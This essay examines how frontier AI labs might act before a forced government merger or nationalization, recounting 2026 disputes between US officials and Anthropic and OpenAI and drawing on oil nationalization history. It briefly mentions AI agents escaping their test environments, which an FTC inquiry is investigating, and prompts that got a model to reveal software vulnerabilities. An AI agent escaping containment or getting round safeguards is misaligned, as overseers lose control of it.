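# How AI Labs Might Act in Advance of Forced Consolidation: Racing, Relocating and Releasing Model Weights

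## What forced consolidation is and why labs might act first

Forced consolidation is a merger or state takeover of rival companies that their owners did not choose. Governments have imposed it on aircraft makers, banks and oil producers. In AI policy, the phrase refers to consolidating the frontier labs, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time. A government could nationalize the labs, which means taking ownership or control of them, or order them to merge into a company that stays private.

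No government has yet forced consolidation on a frontier lab. But American officials threatened one with compulsory powers in 2026, and reportedly talked to others about taking shares, so owners have had reason to consider the possibility. A preemptive response is anything an owner does before a takeover because they expect it. The responses available to a lab, and how much they would damage the government's plan, depend on what the lab consists of.

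### What a frontier lab owns

| Part of the lab | Copying | Moving abroad | Destroying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Cheap and fast | Possible over a network | Easy, by deletion |
| Chips and data centers | Impossible | Slow, and subject to export controls | Mostly not the lab's to destroy |
| Staff | Impossible | One person at a time | A team can break up |
| Methods | Easy for code and documents, slow for know-how | Travels with files and people | Know-how disappears when people leave |
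| Customers | Impossible | They can switch to a foreign supplier | Happens through neglect |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. They are stored as files, which are easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that seizes a lab's servers therefore gets the model without knowing whether it has the only copy. The model would also soon be outdated. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard estimates that a model handed to the government would fall behind the best commercial systems within a quarter, and that within a year it may be worse than what hobbyists run at home.

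Chips stay where they are, but other companies own most of them. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Drawing on that filing, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centers and processors on which Anthropic's models run. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in future purchases from its cloud suppliers, and it must pay much of that even if it uses little of the capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that even the data centers Anthropic is now setting up for itself are leased, at $125.2 billion over five years. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore mostly acquire contracts for computing capacity rather than the hardware itself. The other parties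 to the largest contracts compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its products. Hardware is still the part of a lab that a state can control most easily, because it can put pressure directly on the cloud companies and chip suppliers. jhallard thinks officials could redirect an existing data center to another lab in weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years.

Lab staff can quit, and California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. According to jhallard, the knowledge of a handful of researchers separates a leading lab from a middling one, and a surprising number of those researchers are already too rich to need the job. Hiring talented people also does not necessarily produce a strong team. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard still did not count it among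 the leaders. The state does have one hold over staff, since many of them work on visas.

Some of a lab's methods are recorded in code, datasets and training recipes, which can be copied as easily as weights. The rest is tacit knowledge that people gained by doing the work and could not fully write down. This can complicate a merger even when everybody cooperates. As jhallard points out, a rival lab knows immediately how to use extra chips but may struggle to use an improvement designed around another lab's architecture.

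Customers are the part of a lab that can leave most easily. Kahn attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 to businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. When they leave, the lab loses both their revenue and the data their use supplies for training the next model.

jhallard's picture rests on one engineer's experience, and the essay itself gives a reason to expect it to date. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks when a government squeezes it; one that depends on 15 executives looks like a defense contractor, and governments know how to handle those. If that is right, employees who want to use their leverage have a reason to use it soon.

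### How far state control can go

Outright seizure is the most extreme form of government control over AI labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in mid-2026, describes four stages of escalation. In the first, visibility, labs must report large training runs, submit models for testing and disclose their computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, officials have a say over risky deployments and any release of weights. The third, operational integration, involves classified development work, dependence on defense contracts, and government direction of who gets chips and power. The fourth, hard nationalization, becomes a serious option only if the earlier stages fail or after a crisis.

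People call the stages short of state ownership "soft nationalization", in which the state gains control over what a lab does while private shareholders still own it. According to the Cairo Review, this is already under way in the United States and is more likely to last than a takeover, which would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

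The instruments in this range vary widely in how forceful they are. A government can threaten to stop buying from a company. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, the US government can demand priority for its orders. It can also buy a stake in a company, and the terms attached can matter more than the size of the stake. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration took stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies within about a year, and used its position in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

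A government could go further and take control of the board, perhaps at a low price. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of it would cost the government $200 million, but taking 51 percent would give the same control for $102 million. Anthropic separates control from value much more sharply. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust elects most of the board through a special class of stock, and a company formed by the seven co-founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the general vote. Neither holding has any claim on the profits. A government that took only these could run a company with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion and might pay far less than that. Porcaro calls the legal theory fairly novel and expects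 lawsuits. Still, a lower price makes a takeover more plausible, and ordinary shareholders, who might have only a weak claim to compensation, would have good reason to worry early.

In the most extreme form of forced consolidation, a government merges the labs into a single project. It would probably build the project around a lead lab, whose people and methods would dominate it.

### The case for merging labs, and the case against

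Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest assessment of a merger. The research note considers whether the West should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, in a single project. The argument in favor is that a project with no Western rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety to finish first. A single project would also give foreign intelligence services fewer systems to break into, and pooling chips could lengthen the American lead over China, leaving room to slow down at a dangerous moment.

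Each of these points has a counterargument. A single project would attract heavier attacks, and China might respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. Competing labs also scrutinize one another. Above all, a merger would give an extraordinary amount of power to a few people close to the president. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Much depends on whether a government could regulate several labs well, because if it could, a merger would add little besides the concentration of power.

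Others approach the question through economics. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose running research as national laboratories and computing as a public utility, so that companies stop duplicating one another's enormous training runs. They would also cut pay toward civil-service levels and let anyone who objects leave. That concedes more than it seems to if jhallard is right about the staff. The R Street Institute answers that officials would pick winners, that firms would compete for government favor instead of customers, and that a government with a share in AI companies would be tempted to control what their models tell people.

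### When it pays to act first

An owner has reason to act before a takeover only if three conditions hold. The owner must believe a takeover is likely enough to plan for. There must be time to act before the government does, and acting early must leave the owner better off than waiting.

A rough inequality puts the first and last of these together. Let *p* be the chance of a takeover if the owner does nothing, and *L* the owner's loss if it comes. Let *q* and *M* be the same two quantities once the owner has acted, and let *C* be the cost of acting. Acting first pays when

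*pL* − *qM* > *C*

Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, that it would cost the owner 100, and that some step costing 3 would cut the loss to 60. The gain is 10 − 6 = 4, so the owner acts. Now suppose that the same step alarms the government and raises the chance to 15 percent. The gain shrinks to 10 − 9 = 1, and the owner does better to sit still. The numbers are invented, but the second case is a real problem for a lab that wants to race. The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington toward harder control, and one is a model that crosses a recognized threshold of capability. (The others are a loss of visibility into what labs are doing, military dependence on their models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.)

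The owner also pays *C* even if the takeover never happens. A vague threat should therefore lead to cheap responses, such as lobbying, well before expensive ones, such as moving a headquarters.

Outsiders can't easily tell how likely the labs think a takeover is. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But companies list nearly every conceivable danger in these documents, and Anthropic's includes human extinction. Porcaro thinks that government seizure may be missing. If it is, Anthropic either did not consider seizure likely in October 2026 or preferred not to mention it to prospective shareholders.

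The legal obstacles that make a takeover less plausible would also slow it down, giving labs months to respond. In a sudden crisis they would have only days, enough time to copy model weights but not to move a research team.

### Race, relocate, release, resist, or cooperate

A lab that expects a merger may race, putting more into training and hiring in the hope that the government will choose it as the lead lab. An outsider would have trouble spotting this, because the labs race anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals otherwise.

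A lab may relocate by moving its assets, staff or legal home abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a president could use emergency economic powers to block the transfer of money, equipment and weights. Researchers who resign and take jobs overseas are harder to stop.

A lab may release its model's weights for anyone to download, and nobody can undo the release. This is very expensive for shareholders, because they give away what they were trying to protect. An employee who cares more about keeping the technology out of one government's hands would weigh that loss differently.

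A lab may instead resist politically, through lawsuits, lobbying, advertising and campaign money. In terms of the inequality, resistance mainly lowers the chance of a takeover, whereas racing is meant to reduce the lab's loss if one happens.

Fifth, a lab could cooperate early in return for better terms, offering access to its models or a seat on its board before anyone demands it. The reasoning resembles what people who study the oil industry call the obsolescing bargain, in which a firm loses bargaining power once it has made an investment it cannot easily withdraw. If a lab's leverage lies in people whom software will gradually replace, it may get its best terms now. jhallard sees a downside for the country, since labs competing to be the easiest partner would start to optimize for what officials can measure.

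Four of the five responses can defeat the purpose of the plan that provokes them, even if the merger never happens. A government that wants a merger to calm the race between labs might set off a sprint by announcing it. If the aim is to keep weights away from foreign rivals, a single release makes them available to everyone. If the aim is to preserve a national lead, departing researchers take part of that lead with them. Successful resistance leaves the labs separate and on worse terms with the state.

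The damage can also come slowly. In a hypothetical scenario by jhallard, a government compels a lab to retrain a model. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four senior people leave within a month, and investors lower the company's valuation. The government then has to guarantee the company's debts and ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

Because threats against AI labs are so recent, most of the evidence about preemptive responses comes from other industries. It can show what owners have done when they believed a government was about to take something from them, but not what an AI lab will do. Model weights can be copied onto a portable drive, unlike an oil field, and a lab's staff could resign and rebuild their work in another country more easily than an aircraft factory's workforce could. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that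 comparisons with nuclear weapons are already misdirecting AI policy, and comparisons with sugar or steel can mislead as well. The historical record also probably overrepresents owners who fought takeovers, because they left pamphlets and court cases, while owners who quietly accepted a good price left few records.

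## The United States in 2026: the threats made and what the labs did

American labs spent much of 2026 dealing with officials who wanted more control over them, so their conduct that year is the closest we have to direct evidence of how labs would respond to a threatened takeover. Most of the pressure fell on Anthropic, starting with a military contract.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

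Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, on terms that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, told Anthropic to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the later court opinion. Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract if it refused. Hegseth also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act against it.

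Those last two threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain designation excludes a company whose product is supposedly dangerous, whereas the government would use the Defense Production Act only if it needed that product. Anthropic refused on February 26, and the Pentagon chose to exclude it. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic learned of it by email the next day, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

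Anthropic said it refused because of the two uses it would not permit. Refusing also gave up little revenue, since the whole contract was worth less than half a percent of the company's annualized revenue, which was approaching $47 billion by May. According to Semafor, most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it was trying to recruit. Nobody has documented that recruitment influenced the decision. But if a lab's value lies in people who can quit, as jhallard argues, giving in could have cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth.

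The company then sued, and two courts reached different results because the government had made two parallel designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that it would be a national-security risk for the department or its contractors to keep integrating Claude into the department's information systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law concerns suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data through it, and that Congress passed it with hostile states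 in mind, whereas Anthropic was openly enforcing its contract terms.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On November 20 Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

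A win in court would come too late for Anthropic to keep the Pentagon as a customer. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of classified work had been moved and that the department expected to finish that month. Anthropic can still win a precedent that would make the next designation harder. That would also benefit other labs, which have not paid for the lawsuit.

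A presidential memo in June also barred military suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless they get approval first. A lab that objects to how the military might use its model therefore has to say so before signing a contract, because it may not be able to switch the model off afterwards.

### The June export controls

Three months after the designation, the government acted against Anthropic's commercial products. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards so that the partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received an export-control directive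 barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model.

The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Constantin notes that Indian developers lost access overnight, which gave customers abroad a reason to doubt American suppliers in general.

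The two sides disagree about what triggered the export controls. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's handling of the problem, and Semafor reported that Anthropic had brushed off the White House's concerns. Both accounts could be right, since the flaw may have been minor and Anthropic may still have handled the government's concerns badly.

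Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier labs. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. Over the weekend it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case.

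Anthropic did not mention a lawsuit in either of its statements about the controls, although it was already suing the Pentagon. The simplest explanation is that the controls did more harm to its business. The Pentagon was one customer, whereas the June order took Anthropic's newest models off the market just after it had started the process of going public. Semafor thought the planned share sale added to the pressure to settle. These explanations are inferences that Anthropic has not confirmed, but a court case lasting until September would have kept its best product off sale all summer.

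Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

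Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and have its engineers work alongside the testers. It would quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards. It would supply staff and computing power for joint research, and it would help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of these commitments extended testing arrangements that were nearly two years old, so not all of them resulted from the June order. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

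In under three weeks and without a new law, Anthropic had moved from what the Cairo Review calls visibility to something close to what it calls conditional permission, in which officials have a say over risky releases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) points out that nobody outside knew which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly changes concerning foreign users. That makes it hard for another lab to learn how to avoid the same treatment.

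OpenAI did change its behavior. In late June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, and the documented reason is that the government asked it to. A rival had just lost its newest model, which may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI has not said so.

### Offers of shares

At the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats, which the government could use to block decisions that might harm Americans. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Hours earlier, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attacked the Sanders plan as nationalization (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but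 Trump agrees with Bernie*).

The White House did not say how much stock it wanted or what it would do with the shares. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick favored using them for a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored the children's savings accounts known as Trump Accounts. The talks centered on companies handing over stock voluntarily.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, and in April 2026 he outlined a public wealth fund. He also met Sanders after Sanders announced the bill. By July OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company, and it wanted other labs to give similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had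 proposed a related idea, capital accounts for every citizen, in a policy paper, but Trump's announcement reportedly surprised the company.

OpenAI's stated motive is to let the public share in the gains from AI. Investors who spoke to Axios saw a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor. Fortune (2026) made the commercial case that a small gift before a stock-market listing costs little and earns a lot of goodwill.

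The inequality from the first section gives a rough check on whether fear of a larger taking could explain the offer. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so 5 percent was worth about $42 billion and the half that Sanders wanted was worth about $425 billion. If the gift removed the risk of the Sanders tax, shareholders would come out ahead whenever they put that risk above 10 percent. If the gift only halved the risk, the threshold would be about 19 percent rather than 20, because the tax would apply only to the 95 percent they still held. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress at the time, and a Sanders bill's chances of passing were well below either threshold.

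OpenAI may also have had a more immediate motive for offering the government a stake. When Axios reported the talks, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by holding those models back. This would explain the offer even if nobody at OpenAI expected nationalization. But this motive is an inference, and the 2025 pitch came well before the dispute over releases, so at most it explains why OpenAI kept pressing an old idea.

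Some executives took nationalization seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in early June that he had been telling the heads of other technology companies for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He advised them to stop boasting that AI had replaced workers, which he thought was feeding support for Sanders. Palantir depends on government contracts and Karp likes to provoke, so his warning is better evidence of what executives were hearing than of how many believed it.

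### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed an agreement with them on the safety of what he calls "Super Intelligence". An executive order the same day made that the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The agreement commits companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

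The accord is voluntary and one page long, with no penalties or timeline. Trump described it as "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Companies had a real choice about signing, since Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined, while Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

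The companies that signed gave up almost nothing by making the promises, and the White House was already considering whether to make them compulsory (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). A company that expects binding rules has good reason to help write the voluntary version. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the appeals court and asked for a rehearing two weeks later. It was cooperating with the White House and suing the Pentagon in the same month, so a lab can respond differently to different parts of the government.

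In early October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, but it has no budget or legal authority of its own, so it can't order a merger or pay for a study of one.

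Its members do have power in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Anthropic is suing Michael's department. Because the members can investigate a company or stop buying from it, their requests carry more weight than the Force's own legal position gives them.

### What Anthropic told investors

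Companies that want to sell shares to the public must disclose the risks they face, and can be sued if they leave out something important. Anthropic's prospectus, the Form S-1 it published on October 26, is therefore the fullest account any lab has given of the risks it faces from government. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft, four days before Trump's remarks about stakes and eleven days before the export controls. Its decision to go public was therefore not a response to either, though the Pentagon dispute may have played a part.

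The political risks in the filing are mostly about unequal treatment. Anthropic says influential political figures have criticized its public positions. As Stanciuc summarizes the passage, the company might face investigations, enforcement that similar rivals escape, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. The company also warns that the Commerce Department could bring back the export controls and that Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny.

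The warning about visas matters more for a lab than for most companies, because a lab loses so much of its know-how when researchers leave. Officials could use visa decisions to pressure a lab quietly, without a formal order.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The $200 million contract therefore understates the cost of refusing. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but it would be in trouble if banks and hospitals began to treat it as a risky supplier.

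Nolan discusses the Pentagon dispute under a heading that includes possible nationalization, so the filing may mention seizure, though Porcaro suspects it does not. The passages journalists have quoted concern selective enforcement, lost contracts and new controls, and none describes the government taking ownership of Anthropic or merging it with a rival.

Anthropic tells investors that it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expects to continue despite these risks.

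### No announced departures, and no merger plan

Press coverage of these disputes does not report any frontier lab giving the government's threats as its reason for moving abroad, opening a foreign office or publishing a frontier model's weights. Anthropic's two statements about the export controls do not mention leaving the country or releasing weights, even though the controls had cut off its newest models. This is weak evidence about private planning, because a lab preparing to leave would have good reason to keep quiet, and an office in London or Tokyo could be ordinary expansion.

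Leaving might not have helped, even if the law had allowed it. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees wherever they were. A European base would also have given the company little protection in the Pentagon dispute. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European lab that refused a military use would be relying on its contract, as Anthropic was.

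Racing is harder to rule out, but no lab has said publicly that it sped up because it feared a takeover, and in early June Anthropic and OpenAI joined in publicly urging Congress to adopt more safeguards.

Officials put pressure on the labs, taking a new model off the market within hours and driving a supplier out of the military. But the government does not appear to have formally proposed merging frontier labs during the year. Trump talked about stakes in several companies, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates but owns nothing. The most drastic written plan was Sanders's, which did not come from the administration and would have left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as separate companies.

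We can draw only limited conclusions from the labs' restraint in 2026, because each threat was to a contract, a product or some of the shares, and the owners kept their companies throughout. They still had so much to lose that leaving the country or giving away the weights would have been an extreme response. In a merger, the owners and staff of every lab except the lead lab could lose nearly everything, and we have no example from 2026 of how they would behave then.

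The government also threatened the labs one at a time. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other suppliers got the military work, and OpenAI was offering shares to the government while Anthropic was in court. Labs that gain from one another's trouble have little reason to resist together, and a government planning a merger might count on that. But a plan that named a lead lab would threaten all the others at once.

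## Oil companies that expected nationalization

The threats of 2026 left the labs' owners in place, but between the 1930s and the 1970s several governments did take over oil fields that foreign companies had developed. In Saudi Arabia, the owners could see the takeover coming for years. Economists have since worked out, in theory and with data, what owners do with an asset they expect to lose.

### The obsolescing bargain

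Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, called the usual course of events the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). At first, a country has land that may or may not hold oil, no money to find out and few people trained to drill. A foreign company can invest elsewhere, so it gets generous terms. If it finds oil, the government gains the stronger position, because the risk that justified those terms is gone and the company can't move its wells and pipelines. The government asks for more, and the company usually agrees because a smaller profit is better than abandoning a working field. Meanwhile, local officials and engineers learn the business, until the government needs the company so little that it can take over.

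The Saudi concession began this way. According to *Saudi Arabian Oil Company*, King Ibn Saud disliked giving a foreign company rights to his country's resources but needed the money. He would not allow even a geological survey until Standard Oil of California (Socal, now Chevron) agreed to full terms, because he feared the survey would find nothing. In August 1933 Socal got a sixty-year concession for about $250,000 in gold and $25,000 a year, according to American Heritage's *How and Why the United States Got Involved in the Middle East*. Texaco bought half of it in 1936, and the venture became the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco.

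Oil exports began in 1939, and the king's demands grew almost at once, as *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* recounts. In 1940 Aramco advanced him nearly $3 million against future royalties, and in January 1941 he demanded another $6 million. The war had cut his income from oil and from pilgrims to Mecca, so this was partly desperation. But Aramco had spent heavily in Arabia, had very little to show its shareholders for it, and was in no position to leave, so it asked Washington to pay instead.

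Three decades later, the terms had moved much further in the host government's favor. Around the time of the 1973–74 oil embargo, the Saudi government collected about $7 in royalties and taxes on each barrel, which cost 12 cents to produce, and Aramco kept a little over 50 cents, according to Time's *Shadow over Aramco*.

A government can come close to taking over a company without seizing anything. *Denying Temptation to Grab* counts sharp tax increases and rules that force a company to pay far more than the going wage as partial expropriation. A company that expects such measures may change its whole investment strategy. *Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization* (Di Corato, 2010) treats the government as the holder of an option, a right to take the project whenever it chooses. The company in effect gives the government this option when it sinks its money into the project.

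The US government was the first to try to buy out Aramco's American owners, Socal and Texaco. In 1943 American officials feared that the United States was running out of oil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Roosevelt to acquire a controlling interest in the Saudi concession. Socal and Texaco had been lobbying for American aid to the Saudi king and had offered the government cheap oil in return. Officials asked them to sell the whole concession at cost. The companies refused, fearing that government ownership would put them "at war" with the rest of the industry. They also refused to sell a third of it, and the government gave up in November. It had not threatened to seize the concession, and the companies lost nothing by refusing to sell.

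### Aramco's last years under its American owners

At a meeting in Geneva on May 23, 1973, King Faisal told Aramco officials that he would nationalize the company's operations unless American policy toward Israel changed, according to Senate testimony reported in JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974). Nationalization was already a familiar idea. According to the Wilson Center, Abdullah al-Tariqi, the Saudi oil minister in the early 1960s, had embraced it after he lost his post in 1962, and the policy had succeeded in Latin America in the late 1930s and failed in Iran.

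Aramco's four American owners, now Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Socal, spent the following months lobbying the US government on behalf of the Saudi government, which was threatening them. Socal's chairman wrote to employees and shareholders urging support for "the aspirations of the Arab people", and had to retract the letter after heavy criticism. In October the owners warned President Nixon against more military aid to Israel. The subcommittee's chief counsel said its investigators had found no evidence that the lobbying changed American policy.

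The company had been spending money to win goodwill in Saudi Arabia for much longer. It built roads, power stations and schools, and critics have accused it of using such projects to keep Saudis from learning to run the industry themselves, according to *Prosocial Policies and Impression Management*. An Aramco manager told *Time* that the spending was what the company ought to do "to stay here as long as we could."

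Aramco also raised its output from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1970 to 8.2 million in September 1973, or roughly 30 percent a year, and was aiming for 11 million. Critics suspected that its owners were emptying the fields while they still could.

The best evidence for the suspicion is how hard Aramco was pushing its equipment. W. W. Messick of Socal, Aramco's top technical officer, told the Senate subcommittee that the embargo took the company "off the hook". Technical problems and late equipment deliveries had been about to force it to cut production anyway. The owners also had a plausible motive. Even without a threat of nationalization, the concession would have expired in the 1990s, and they had no claim on oil still in the ground after that.

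The owners' account is that the company expanded to meet demand. *Energy to the World*, Saudi Aramco's own history, attributes the expansion to a sharp rise in world oil demand in the early 1970s. The late deliveries fit this account too, since a company rushing to fill orders will also need supplies faster than its suppliers can deliver them.

Aramco officials answered the charge of damaging the fields by telling Congress's auditors that most Saudi fields were not rate sensitive, according to GAO's *Critical Factors Affecting Saudi Arabia's Oil Decisions* (1978). In a rate-sensitive reservoir, fast pumping reduces the total amount of oil that can ever be recovered. The auditors visited in late 1977 and found no sign of excessive pressure loss. Relative to its reserves, Aramco was pumping far more slowly than American producers. But the visit came four years after the surge, and the company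 did not give the auditors full access to its records.

None of this settles the motive, because an owner who fears losing a field can pump faster without harming it. The economist Ali Johany (1979) proposed an explanation that does not depend on memos. He argued that the oil price rose in the 1970s partly because fields passed from companies that expected to lose them, and so sold oil quickly, to governments that expected to keep them and sold it more slowly.

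Later Saudi output weakens the case that fear of expropriation drove the surge in production. By 1977 the Saudi government was deciding how much to pump, and Aramco averaged 9.2 million barrels a day, more than the companies' peak when they were in control. The government then set a ceiling of 8.5 million, close to the level of September 1973, though it had no expropriation to fear. The comparison is loose, because prices were much higher by then and the Saudis had diplomatic reasons to keep the West supplied. Still, it suggests that demand could account for most of the surge, with fear of a takeover adding an unknown amount.

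Aramco's owners did better than an expropriated company might expect. Saudi Arabia bought its stake, raising it from 25 percent to 60 percent in 1974, and by 1978 was close to an agreement on the rest. It kept Aramco on to run the fields for a fee. In 1977 the four owners still took about 94 percent of the oil and earned $810 million, or around 27 cents a barrel, roughly half the profit per barrel that Time had reported a few years earlier. The kingdom needed someone to sell the oil, and its own state company marketed only 6 percent. Iran had the same need after nationalizing its oil in 1951, and it resumed exports through a consortium of the major Western companies, which controlled the outlets.

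### Why a threat speeds up extraction

Ngo Van Long provided a theoretical basis for the critics' suspicion in *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization* (1975). An owner can sell a barrel now and bank the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Without a threat of nationalization, waiting makes sense only if the price will rise by at least the interest rate. Long added a chance that the state takes the field at some unknown date. The owner then needs a faster price rise to justify waiting, because the state may take the oil before the owner can sell it.

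The threat of seizure can make owners sell their oil much faster. If the interest rate is 4 percent, pumping costs nothing, and customers buy 2 percent more whenever the price falls by 1 percent, owners who face no threat sell 8 percent of their remaining oil each year. A 10 percent yearly chance of seizure without compensation has the same effect as raising the interest rate to 14 percent, so owners sell 28 percent each year.

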